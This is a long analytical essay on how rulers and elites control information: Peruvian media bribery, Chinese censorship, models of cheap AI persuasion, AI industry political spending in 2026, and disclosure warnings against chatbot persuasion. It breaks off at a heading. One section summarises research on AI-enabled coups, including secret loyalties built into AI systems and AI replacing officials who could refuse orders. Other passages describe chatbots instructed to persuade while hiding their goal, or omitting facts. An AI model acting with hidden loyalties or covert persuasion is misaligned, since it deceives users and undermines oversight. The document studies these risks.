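*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) describes regimes whose leaders hold elections, use relatively little violence and stay in power mainly by convincing the public that they govern well. The paper's examples include Alberto Fujimori's Peru, Vladimir Putin's Russia and Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took office in the 1980s had more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took office in the 2000s.

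### A ruler, an informed minority and everyone else

The theory behind this work is close to the five-step argument because it divides citizens by what they know. In *How Modern Dictators Survive*, Guriev and Treisman (2015) model it as a game between a ruler, a small informed group and the general public. The ruler is either competent or incompetent, and the economy has good years more often under a competent one. The informed group, such as people with access to independent media, knows which kind he is, while the public has to guess. Only the public is numerous enough to overthrow him, so the informed need its help.

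The players move in this order:

1. The economy has a good or a bad year. The ruler and the informed see which, but the public doesn't.
2. The ruler decides how much to spend on propaganda, on censorship and on paying the informed to keep quiet. The public gets the rest as income and services.
3. Each informed group either takes the money or tries to tell the public that the ruler is incompetent.
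4. The censors block some of these messages, and the ruler pays the groups that kept quiet.
5. The public considers its living standards, the propaganda and any criticism that got through, and then keeps the ruler or overthrows him.

A competent ruler can demonstrate his competence for free, but an incompetent one has to fake it. If living standards are acceptable, an incompetent ruler's chances are

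probability of survival = *p* × [1 − (1 − *x*)*s*]

where *p* is the probability that his propaganda is convincing, *s* is the share of the informed who speak out, and *x* is the share of their messages that he blocks. If *p* is 75%, half the informed speak out and he blocks 60% of what they send, he survives with a probability of 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%.

An incompetent ruler also needs money, which he has only in a good year. He then gives the public the living standards of a bad year and spends the difference on manipulation. Citizens see a poor year, hear a convincing excuse and no criticism, and reasonably conclude that their ruler may well be competent but unlucky. In a bad year he has no money to spare for manipulation, so he loses power.

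When he buys the silence of all the informed, the formula becomes

probability of survival = spare money / (cost of fully convincing propaganda + price of silence)

The informed charge the ruler for their silence, and they charge proportionally less if the propaganda might fail anyway. Suppose a good year leaves him 60 million to spare, fully convincing propaganda costs 80 million, and silence costs 20 million if the propaganda is certain to work. Certain survival would cost 100 million, so with 60 million he has a 60% chance. If the informed group triples in size, he has three times as many people to compensate for living under a bad ruler. Silence then costs 60 million, the total rises to 140 million, and his chance falls to 60/140, or 43%.

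Censorship would work less well for him in this example. If blocking every message costs 50 million, his best plan is to spend 30 million on censorship and 30 million on propaganda, which gives him a 22.5% chance. Censorship also becomes more expensive as the informed group grows. In Guriev and Treisman (2020), the published version of the theory, informational autocracies become democracies once there are too many informed people to bribe or censor.

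Public inattention helps a ruler mainly because people miss warnings. In a draft of *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2018) named the size of the informed group and the public's attentiveness to political messages as deciding factors. The published article replaced attentiveness with how easily the state can monopolise the media.

Easy manipulation can also hurt the ruler. If he has a lot of spare money, the public knows he could fake everything, so it ignores good news and overthrows whoever is in charge during a poor year, even a competent ruler. The formula implies the same result if faking becomes very cheap.

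Guriev and Treisman think the model also fits most illiberal democracies, but an election should make the ruler's task harder. Because revolting is hard, citizens put up with a ruler they suspect is somewhat worse than his likely replacement. Voting him out is much easier. In the model, when a ruler is easier to remove, the public tolerates him less, and he must pay the informed more to stay silent because they have more to gain from a change. The same budget should therefore buy him less security in a democracy with fair elections.

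The theory predicts that the informed will see through the regime more often than others. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup polls from 2006 to 2017 in more than 120 countries, using a university-level education as a rough sign of being informed. In countries with a free press, people with and without that education were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. In countries without one, the less educated were more likely to say so, by up to almost 8 percentage points. The highly educated also approved of the national leadership less than the less educated did in authoritarian states and flawed democracies, but more in established democracies.

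These results fit the theory, but an 8-point gap is modest for a system that supposedly depends on the difference between the two groups. Many people without degrees evidently notice censorship. Education is also a poor measure of political knowledge, and people in authoritarian states may hide their opinions from pollsters.

### Peru: the price of silence

Peru in the 1990s had opposition parties, regular elections, courts and a formally free press. Its president, Alberto Fujimori, suspended Congress in 1992, and his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, ran much of the state through bribery. Montesinos demanded written receipts and filmed many of the payments. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to compare the bribes he paid to neutralise each check on the government, and found that a television owner received about 100 times as much as a judge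 or politician.

| Recipients | Typical monthly payment | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in the higher courts | $5,000–10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000–20,000 | Under $300,000 |
| Television channels | $500,000–1,500,000 for the three most expensive | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess, because McMillan and Zoido had no payment records for many of them.

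McMillan and Zoido think television owners could demand larger bribes than politicians mainly because a single unbribed channel could expose the government to the whole country, however many others Montesinos had bought. He needed only some of the politicians, so he could easily replace one who asked for too much. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, and Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to join it, which gave it two more seats than a majority required. He paid another five to stay in their parties as informants. Television owners were also richer than judges, so a small bribe would have impressed them less, though their channels were deep in debt.

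Judges and opposition politicians also depended on television to tell the public what they had found. Montesinos boasted that no channel had aired an opposition candidate's press conference, saying, "It never existed." One small cable channel had shown the conference.

The formal model doesn't capture how much a single large channel can matter, because it assumes that the public in effect hears one randomly chosen message. If nine of ten equal groups keep quiet in the model, the tenth has only a one-in-ten chance of being heard, even without censorship. A ruler can therefore buy the silence of an elite split into many small groups cheaply. Peru had few television owners, and any of them could reach millions of people, so they could charge far more.

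Montesinos paid to control both what news outlets reported and what they left out. Under its contract, Channel 2 received $500,000 a month. In return, it let him review the news before each broadcast and agreed to show nothing about presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval. One tabloid had set prices, charging $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline.

Montesinos worried much less about the informed. Educated and affluent Peruvians could read criticism of the government in the newspaper *El Comercio*, but he dismissed its print run of 80,000. He worried about Channel 4, which he said reached 2 million people. The government did harass independent journalists, but Montesinos mostly let well-informed people talk to each other and kept them from reaching everyone else by buying what Prat calls attention share.

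We can infer from the prices how much Montesinos valued television, but not how many votes it changed. He made at least one serious misjudgement in never buying Channel N, the cable channel that had shown the press conference. The channel belonged to *El Comercio* and had only tens of thousands of subscribers. On 14 September 2000, opposition politicians released a video that his bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed him paying a congressman $15,000 to change sides. Channel N showed the video repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. The bribed channels then began showing it too. Fujimori soon fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

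The video was one of several reasons he fell. Economic growth had averaged just 1.2% a year since 1998, and a blatantly rigged election had brought people onto the streets a few months earlier. In Ukraine, secret recordings of President Leonid Kuchma also became public in 2000. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out. Guriev and Treisman argue that those protests led to the Orange Revolution four years later.

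### Italy: entertainment first, politics later

Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, reached some Italian towns several years before others in the 1980s. According to an early version of a study by Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2015), it showed only light entertainment until 1985. Berlusconi first ran for office in 1994. The researchers compared similar towns that received the network earlier or later to test whether years of quiz shows and soap operas had affected how people voted.

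Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2019) found in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* that people with early access to Silvio Berlusconi's entertainment channels were more likely to vote for his party in 1994, and that the effect lasted for five elections. It came from the heaviest viewers, who were the very young and the elderly. The overall difference was about one percentage point of the vote, which could decide a close election but would not keep an unpopular government in office.

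People who had watched the network as children were also less cognitively sophisticated and less civic-minded as adults. Durante and colleagues think this made them more receptive to Berlusconi's populist language. Angelucci and De Sio (2023), in *The Cultural (Even More Than Political) Legacy of Entertainment TV*, propose instead that the programmes promoted values that later made his politics appealing. Only the first explanation, in which television made some viewers worse at judging politicians, supports the idea that control over media makes people easier to manipulate. In the second, viewers could still judge politicians well but wanted different things.

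Neither explanation requires a political message or a plan. Berlusconi's network may simply have shown what attracted viewers and advertisers, and he benefited years later. An AI assistant designed to keep people entertained could also have political effects its supplier never intended, although the Italian evidence can't show what direction those effects would take.

Italy remained a democracy under Berlusconi, who lost the elections of 1996 and 2006 and resigned for the last time in 2011, during a debt crisis. His influence over news had limits even while he was prime minister. Ruben Durante and Brian Knight (2012) found that news on the main public channel moved to the right after his coalition took office in 2001, and that some left-leaning viewers switched to a public channel that hadn't changed. They could switch because they noticed the slant and had another channel to watch.

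### China: small obstacles and low demand

A government can keep most people away from information by making it harder to get. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts calls this method friction. A foreign website loads slowly, a search leaves out the relevant page, or a reader needs special software to reach a blocked site. A determined person can get round these obstacles, but most people don't bother. If political knowledge is worth only a few cents to a person, as in Downs's calculation, a short delay can be enough to put them off.

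Making information harder to reach separates people by how much they care about it. Roberts found that Chinese people who got around the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites, tended to be better educated and more interested in politics than those who didn't. The government can tolerate some people getting around it as long as what they learn doesn't spread widely.

Obvious censorship can backfire. Guriev and Treisman, citing Roberts, report that blocking a website outright encourages people to get round the firewall, while making the site harder to find does not. When China suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, many users installed software to keep using it. William Hobbs and Roberts found that these users then used the software to visit other blocked sites, including political ones they had not been looking for.

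Distraction also makes unwelcome information less prominent. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts (2017) studied leaked records of people who posted on social media for the Chinese government. They estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year. Most of the posts praised the country or changed the subject, and very few argued with critics, so skill at winning arguments would have added little.

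People who have stopped looking for censored news may not read it even when they can. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Yuyu Chen and David Yang report an 18-month field experiment with about 1,800 university students in Beijing. They gave some of them free software to access the uncensored internet. Nearly half of those students never used it, and almost none of those who used it spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

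Chen and Yang also encouraged some students to read foreign news for a few months by paying them for correct answers in quizzes about it. These students kept reading after the payments stopped. They learned more about politically sensitive events, trusted the government less and became more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They had probably lacked interest before because they didn't know what they were missing, and a temporary incentive was enough to change that. They passed on some of what they learned to their roommates, but too little for the news to spread far by itself.

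The students attended elite universities, so the pattern isn't limited to uneducated people, nor is it limited to China. In 2015, 70% of Russians used the internet at least once a month, but 69% still got their national news mainly from state television, according to polling cited by Guriev and Treisman. Only 21% thought it gave a full and objective picture. Another 46% believed they could get a lot of useful and objective information from it, which is enough trust for a ruler who mixes propaganda with real news.

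China was not a democracy during this research, and its system of control is still in place. The experiment shows how individual students changed when they read uncensored news, but not what would happen if the whole country could read it at once and people knew their neighbours were reading it too.

### How much of this applies to a technocratic elite

Few of the people in these cases were technocrats. Montesinos was a former army officer who ran a secret police force, and Berlusconi was a businessman who became a politician. Many Chinese leaders of the 1990s and 2000s had trained as engineers, but they held power through the Communist Party. Berlusconi most resembles an AI supplier, because before he sought office he owned a system that millions of people used every day.

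Singapore comes closest to technocratic rule. Lee Kuan Yew's government based much of its claim to power on economic management, and it controlled the press through friendly shareholders and lawsuits against journalists. Guriev and Treisman counted words in leaders' speeches and found that Lee used the language of economic performance more than anyone else in their sample, about as often as International Monetary Fund briefings do. Such words made up 2.3% of the speeches of the five informational autocrats, compared with 1.9% for democratic leaders and 1.0% for openly violent dictators. These averages are rough because they cover so few leaders, but they suggest that a reputation for expertise, deserved or not, helps a ruler who wants to avoid relying on fear.

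The cases suggest that controlling widely used channels and keeping informed people quiet mattered at least as much as being persuasive. The survival formula implies the same. If all the informed speak out and nobody blocks them, *s* is 1 and *x* is 0, so an incompetent ruler falls even if his propaganda is flawless. An AI that produced very persuasive arguments for the government would not save him unless he could also keep journalists and opponents from reaching the public. Once he had done that, better propaganda would help him a great deal.

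Most of these rulers could also use the power of the state. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Peru's Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. After his channel investigated the intelligence service, the government stripped him of his citizenship, so he could no longer legally own a television station, and a compliant judge handed control to other shareholders. An AI supplier has no such power over a critical newspaper. A government could seize control of an AI supplier this way, but in a working democracy it would have to get past independent courts. In Peru, McMillan and Zoido found that Montesinos had already bribed many of the judges.

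The choice of cases may also mislead. We know what Montesinos paid because he kept records and then lost power. A more careful operation that is still running would leave much less evidence. But writing about media control rarely discusses leaders who bought television stations and gained nothing from them.

Peruvians who saw the video on television learned about the bribe and knew that millions of others had seen it too. McMillan and Zoido argue that this shared knowledge helped them act together, because protesting is pointless, and often dangerous, for someone who expects to be alone. AI assistants answer each user privately, which could be an important difference. Someone who learned about a bribe from a chatbot wouldn't know whether anyone else had, and if the chatbot left the bribe out of its answers, there would be no missing broadcast for users to notice.

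## Whether cheaper persuasion would entrench one elite

Montesinos paid over $3 million a month to keep Peru's television channels on his side. If AI made public support much cheaper to win, whoever governs would not necessarily become harder to remove. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) found that what an elite would do with cheaper persuasion depends a great deal on whether it has a rival.

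### An elite that needs a majority

The model has two possible policies, such as keeping free buses or scrapping them. The elite wants one of them, but an event it can't foresee, such as a recession or a scandal, could change which one it wants next period. A policy needs majority support, and if the public is split exactly in half, the elite chooses. Getting the policy it wants is worth *H* to the elite.

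The elite can also pay to change people's minds. Moving a share *x* of the public costs *c*(*x*), which is convex, so each extra person costs more to persuade than the one before. Kunievsky leaves the elite's motives open, so a health ministry that wants to save lives and a clique that wants to enrich itself have the same incentives in the model.

In the last period, the elite has no future to plan for. If most people already back its policy, it does nothing. Otherwise it buys just enough support to reach one half, provided this costs less than *H*. It therefore moves opinion only if its support is within a distance Δ (delta) of one half, where

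*c*(Δ) = *H*

Suppose the cost is *kx*² and *H* is 1. Then *k*Δ² = 1, so Δ = 1/√*k*.

| Cost parameter *k* | Δ | Largest opposing majority the elite would overturn |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 60% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 70% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 100% |

Once *k* falls to 4, the elite can win over even a public that unanimously opposes its policy. Higher stakes have the same effect as cheaper persuasion, because an elite that values its policy more will spend more on persuasion. Kunievsky doesn't estimate *k* for any real country, so we can't use the model to judge how close we are to the bottom row.

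### Why a lone elite would want a divided public

An elite that expects to change its mind has a reason to keep the public evenly split. Suppose *k* is 25 and the elite is equally likely to want either policy next period. If the public is evenly split, the elite will get its way without spending anything, so its position is worth 1. If 60% support one policy, the elite has a 50% chance of having to spend 0.25 to overturn the majority, so its position is worth 0.875. If 80% support one policy, overturning the majority would cost more than getting its way is worth. The elite then gets its way only when it agrees with the majority, so its position is worth 0.5.

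The elite may weaken a majority that agrees with it. If 60% of the public already support the policy it wants today, its best plan over two periods is to reduce that support to about 57%. This lowers its payoff by 0.03 now but raises the expected value of the next period from 0.875 to 0.944. Over a long horizon, the elite either leaves opinion alone or moves it closer to an even split, and it never shifts opinion that is already evenly split.

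Cheaper persuasion makes it worthwhile for the elite to break up more majorities. When the cost parameter *k* is 25, the elite would leave an 80% majority alone, but when *k* is 4 it would start to break it up. Kunievsky also proves that lower costs produce larger shifts in opinion if the value of the future is held fixed. But cheaper persuasion would also make future policy changes cheaper, which reduces the need to prepare for them. His numerical solutions allow for this and still show opinion moving to an even split more quickly when costs are low.

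"Polarised" in this model means only that the public is evenly split. A town where half the people mildly prefer free buses and half mildly oppose them is as polarised as possible, even if nobody argues about it.

More importantly, the model assumes that the lone elite can't lose office. Its results describe how an already entrenched elite would act, so they can't show that cheap persuasion entrenches an elite.

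### What a rival changes

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy. The two take turns in office, and only the one in office can shift opinion. An evenly split public is now dangerous for the elite in office, because its rival can sway that public just as easily after taking over.

Suppose elite A is in office, 60% of the public support its policy, and there is an 80% chance that it will want the same policy next period. With *k* at 25, if A leaves opinion alone, elite B will take office and reverse the policy at a cost of 0.25. But if A first raises support to 70%, a reversal would cost B the full value of the policy, so B will leave it in place. A therefore spends 0.25 for an 80% chance of having the policy it wants while it is out of office. Kunievsky calls such a majority a "semi-lock". It also binds A if A later changes its mind.

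This looks more like entrenchment, though of a policy rather than a government. It also requires persuasion to be fairly expensive. With *k* at 4, only a unanimous public would deter B, and if costs fell any further, no majority would. In Kunievsky's long-run simulations, high costs can preserve large majorities, while low costs push the public back towards an even split. Each elite then gets the policy it wants while in office and loses it after leaving. So when rivals have equally good technology, very cheap persuasion makes entrenchment harder.

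In the model in *AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025), by contrast, competition between parties can encourage platforms to make money from targeted advertisements, which polarise voters and then the parties. These effects disappear when one party is dominant. The models' results differ partly because Kunievsky's elites choose how divided the public should be, whereas in the other model division is a by-product of how platforms make money. We therefore can't infer from a divided public that somebody intended the division.

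### Where the assumptions matter

Kunievsky's model assumes that opinion stays where an elite puts it until someone pays to move it again. But in the contest with expert humans, only about 15% of AI's effect was left after ten months. If A raised a majority from 60% to 70% and the gain faded in the same way, the majority would be below 62% after ten months, and B could overturn it by spending about a third of what the policy is worth. Splitting the public in advance would also be less useful if people drifted back to their old views.

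The model also assumes that enough spending can produce any shift in opinion, but some shifts may be impossible at any price. Field experiments on election campaigns have found average effects close to zero, even where voters saw hundreds of advertisements. If no campaign could move more than 5% of the public, Δ would never exceed 0.05, and a majority of 56% would be safe however cheap messages became. The model also doesn't allow persuasion to backfire or the opposition to respond while it is out of office, as real oppositions routinely do.

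Finally, all the citizens in the model are identical, so there is no less informed group for the elite to exploit. Suppose that half the public is inattentive, and that both halves initially cost the same to persuade, with an overall *k* of 25. If the cost of persuading the inattentive half then fell to a quarter, the elite would get four fifths of its converts from that half. The overall *k* would fall to 10 and Δ would rise to 0.32, so the elite could overturn a majority of 82% instead of 70%. If the inattentive half instead became four times as expensive to persuade, because its members kept closing the chat window, *k* would rise to 40 and Δ would fall to 0.16. The evidence suggests that the less informed are only slightly easier to persuade once they are listening, so the cost of reaching them could easily matter more than that difference.

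Even if less informed voters were cheap to persuade, manipulating them would be a poor way for one elite to entrench its control if a rival could also reach them, because the rival could win them back just as cheaply.

### Unequal access

Kunievsky gives both elites the same costs. Suppose instead that A has better AI, with a *k* of 4, while B still has a *k* of 25. A can raise its support from 60% to 70% at a cost of only 0.04, and B still can't afford to reverse it. If B builds a large majority of its own, A can overturn it. In this version, A's advantage comes from having better AI than B, and it would disappear if B got the same AI.

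Hackenburg and colleagues warn that contests now decided by people's motivation, reasoning and rhetorical skill could come to depend on access to the most powerful AI. A campaign or lobbying firm with that access, they argue, might defeat rivals who have a stronger case.

The gaps in persuasiveness between models have so far been much smaller than the sixfold difference in cost between A and B. In the *Science* experiments, bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, and extra training made a small open model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o released less than a year earlier. An exclusive lead that small might decide a close election, but rivals could catch up before the next one. A lead could last longer if suppliers kept their best models to themselves.

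Cheap persuasion could also help groups that could never afford much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues paid professional canvassers £140 an hour, and a typical conversation in their first experiment lasted 14 minutes, so a canvasser working without a break would cost about £33 per conversation. A chatbot conversation costs about 5 cents. A tenants' association with £500 could pay for about 15 conversations with canvassers, or for thousands with a chatbot that persuades better.

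But the association would still have to find thousands of people willing to talk to its chatbot. Recruiting them costs far more than running the chatbot, and a richer rival can always buy more advertisements. AI does more to help a poorer group argue as well as its rival than to help it reach as many people.

### The power of the supplier

A supplier could have power even if everyone had equal access to its model. If both parties in an election use the same assistant, neither has an advantage, but the supplier decides which requests the assistant refuses and how it describes the candidates to other users. xAI's changes to Grok showed how quickly an owner can alter an assistant's answers. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that when AI systems shape what citizens see and believe before public institutions have noticed a new story, the state's authority comes to depend on those systems. It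 also lists ways to resist, including legislation, nationalisation and refusing to adopt AI.

The supply of leading models is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that five companies control the models that increasingly stand between people and the world, and that this concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse. However, a company's share of business use is weak evidence of its influence over voters, and the three companies that share the 88% still compete with each other.

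Prat's attention share is a better measure of political power. If the 10% of survey respondents who get news from chatbots each week followed seven sources apiece, one of them a chatbot, all chatbots together would have an attention share of 1.4%. Under Prat's formula, a single owner of them all could overturn a lead of at most about 1.5 points. If everyone used the same assistant as one of four sources, its share would be 25% and its owner could overturn a lead of 33 points, assuming that every voter took its answers at face value. Concentrated supply therefore becomes much more dangerous if people rely on assistants for news and drop their other sources.

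### What AI money bought in 2026

Suppliers and their investors can also seek power through political spending. In the 2026 American midterms, much of their money went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal elections. One network, Leading the Future, wants light federal regulation. Its donors include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The other, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received much of its money from Anthropic. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of these groups.

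The groups had nondescript names, and many of their advertisements were generic. One ad praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies and fighting for local jobs. A voter who distrusted AI companies would have had no reason to suspect that an AI company was behind it.

The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Bores lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much. The victory also cost Leading the Future some of its funding. After a backlash from OpenAI's employees, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, and another major donor later said he would give no more.

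Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed, 41 won, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First. These figures don't show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Backing likely winners does little to change results, but it may earn goodwill in Congress. But after Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose.

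Elon Musk more closely matches the elite in the five-step argument, because he controls both an AI supplier and a social media platform. He was also the election's largest donor, giving more than $445 million, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. About $205 million of that supported Ken Paxton's losing Senate campaign in Texas, though it may still have won Paxton some votes.

Heavy spending seemed more effective against a Californian ballot measure for a one-off 5% tax on billionaires' wealth. Opponents outspent supporters by 250 to 1, and the measure appeared likely to fail. It may have been unpopular anyway. But spending should have the most influence on ballot measures, because voters have no party label to guide them.

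Lobbying is cheaper and doesn't require changing voters' minds. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that between July and September 2026, Nvidia, which makes AI chips, declared $2.15 million of federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. The companies use different accounting methods, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The Project On Government Oversight, the watchdog behind the analysis, found that the three companies' combined spending was 61% higher than in the same quarter of 2025. Meta spent more than any of them, at $5.9 million, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

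These are small sums for such companies, but NDTV Profit points out that a determined opponent can block or dilute legislation much more easily than its supporters can pass it. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto.

### Divided elites and distrustful voters

The midterms are evidence against the fourth step of the argument, that a single small group controls the AI. The two networks supported opposite sides in several primaries, and their donors disagree about who should regulate the industry and how strictly. But this rivalry protects voters only on the questions where the two sides disagree. Both sides promote AI, and both would presumably oppose a law that banned their products. According to Infobae, OpenAI also lobbied on antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Sharing safety information could benefit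 everyone, but that kind of cooperation also makes an alliance easier.

Distrust may also limit what an elite can achieve, but not all experts are distrusted. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (2025), by Viktoria Cologna and colleagues, reports that average trust in scientists among 71,922 people was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. The AI industry is in a weaker position in the United States, where two thirds of midterm voters told the NBC exit poll that AI will do society more harm than good. *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, describes how Democrats in Texas and Ohio won by campaigning on unease about data centres. A scientific agency might therefore win support for a policy by openly backing it, but an AI company might do better to hide its involvement.

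Distrust can also help an elite if it extends to the newspapers, judges and opposition politicians who would expose that elite. It is hard to manipulate people through sources they don't believe, but those sources also can't easily warn them.

### From persuasion to lasting power

In Kunievsky's model, a majority gets its policy immediately, but in most democracies a government with a majority still has to deal with courts, a free press and the next election. For example, an elite could persuade the public that free buses should end and then lose in court because it had ignored a contract.

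But an elite could use persuasion to weaken those limits. Suppose a government persuades 52% of voters to approve a constitutional change that lets it appoint all the judges. Those judges would still be in office ten months later, even if AI's effect on opinion had almost disappeared. They might then approve new electoral districts that let the government stay in office with 45% of the vote. With *k* at 25, it could recover from 25% support instead of 30%. Fading effects make permanent persuasion expensive, but they are much less of an obstacle to an elite that needs to win only one vote.

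Winning once is still hard, because opponents usually fight such a change publicly and the field evidence suggests that persuasion achieves least in high-profile contests. An elite could instead try to persuade a few dozen legislators or party officials, which would attract less attention.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, consider a wider range of ways a small group could seize power. They focus on senior officials or company leaders who might get exclusive access to future AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes their warning that such access could also aid ordinary democratic backsliding, by supplying political strategy and propaganda and by finding legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards.

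Their most important argument doesn't depend on public opinion. Even dictators today need soldiers to fight for them and civil servants to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did the same work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. Someone might also build secret loyalties into the systems during development in order to control them later. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) outlines three routes to power: subverting an existing army, building a private one out of AI-controlled weapons, and using elected office to dismantle checks and balances. Only the last resembles the five-step argument.

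*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also describes economic routes to entrenchment. A company with a temporary lead could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use its influence to shape regulation in its favour. As with the constitutional change, the advantage could outlast the lead that produced it.

This reasoning is about systems that don't yet exist or that nobody has used in this way. AI already beats elite debaters in text conversations but has had no visible effect on who governs, which is a reason not to assume that superhuman skill at persuasion leads directly to power. Operating weapons or running a tax office is different because neither requires millions of voters to pay attention.

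*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentration of power alone doesn't establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it has to explain why the available ways of correcting it would fail. An argument based on persuasion alone has trouble meeting that standard, because opponents can answer back and voters can change their minds. An argument based on the loss of human cooperation comes closer, because democracies correct abuses partly through officials who refuse unlawful orders, and automation could remove those officials.

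If an AI supplier allied with a head of government, they would need the cooperation of fewer other people than either would need alone, because the supplier has the AI and the head of government has the powers of the state. They could form this alliance even if most voters disliked both of them.

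## What could protect the less informed

Courts and officials can stop an elite from turning influence into lasting power, but they can't help a voter during a conversation with a persuasive chatbot. The easiest way to protect that voter is to give them a warning.

### Warnings and disclosed purposes

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Reed Orchinik and David Rand tested a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning, shown to some participants, said that language models can sound confident without being balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may emphasise one side of an issue. Everyone then talked with a model that tried to change their mind, about housing policy in the first experiment and about one of 15 political questions in the second. The warning reduced the model's effect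 on people's views by 48% (plausible range 37% to 60%). Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable further difference. The warning didn't significantly reduce participants' trust in generative AI in general.

The effect was small, at 1.8 points on a 0 to 100 scale in the first experiment and just over 3 points in the second. But the percentage may understate the protection. The model usually argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody argues with them. A warning can't prevent that part of the change. The percentage could also overstate the protection, because people who have just read about manipulation may be reluctant to admit that a chatbot persuaded them. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

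*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared a notice about what a chatbot was with one about what it was trying to do. In July 2026, the study had 1,500 British adults talk with the same chatbot, which argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign.

| What participants saw | Shift towards the chatbot's side (points) |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 |
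| A notice that they were talking to an AI | 13.1 |
| The same notice, plus the chatbot's goal and instructions | 6.3 |

The researchers estimate that the longer notice reduced persuasion on all 60 policies. Among people who saw it, 15.5% openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once, compared with about 7% of the others. They also viewed the campaign less favorably, but they weren't noticeably angrier. The notice revealed the chatbot's goal, its methods and its instruction to hide that goal all at once, so the experiment can't show which disclosure mattered most.

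### Why purpose matters more than authorship

The notice that identified the chatbot as an AI may have failed partly because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI, including those who saw no notice. But labels also fail when they do provide new information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a written argument for one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. Nearly everyone who saw an AI label believed it, but the argument was about as persuasive as it was without one, with a difference of 0.1 points and a margin of error of about 1.8 either way.

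A source's purpose affects how much its choice of facts should count as evidence. Suppose a resident thinks free buses are equally likely to be a good or a bad idea. Suppose also that 70% of the relevant facts favour free buses if they are a good idea, and 30% do if they are a bad one. A neutral source that picks three facts at random will pick three favourable ones 34% of the time if free buses are a good idea (0.7³) and 3% of the time if they are a bad one (0.3³). After hearing three favourable facts from this source, the resident should be about 93% confident that free buses are a good idea. A campaign for free buses would find three favourable facts in either case, so hearing the same facts from the campaign should leave the resident at 50%.

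Learning that a machine picked the facts doesn't help the resident tell these sources apart, because both could be machines. Real arguments are less clear-cut, since a single fact may matter a lot no matter who mentions it. So people who knew the chatbot's purpose had some reason to move by 6.3 points, though they may also have given its claims too much weight.

Authorship matters more for pictures than for arguments. The quality of an argument about bus fares doesn't depend on who wrote it, but a photograph is evidence because a camera recorded something that happened, and an AI-generated image lacks that connection. *Labeling AI-generated media online* reports two experiments in which labels reduced belief in the claims implied by AI-generated images, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations.

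Some earlier studies did find that people responded less favorably to AI text. In one experiment described in *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI instead of a human. But people can rate an argument poorly and still change their minds after reading it.

Warnings can also make people discount accurate information. In the earlier experiment, the chatbot was correcting misconceptions, and a warning about political bias made it less persuasive. A health ministry that openly disclosed its aims might persuade fewer people to get vaccinated, while a dishonest campaign would not disclose its aims. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit.

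### People who don't read warnings

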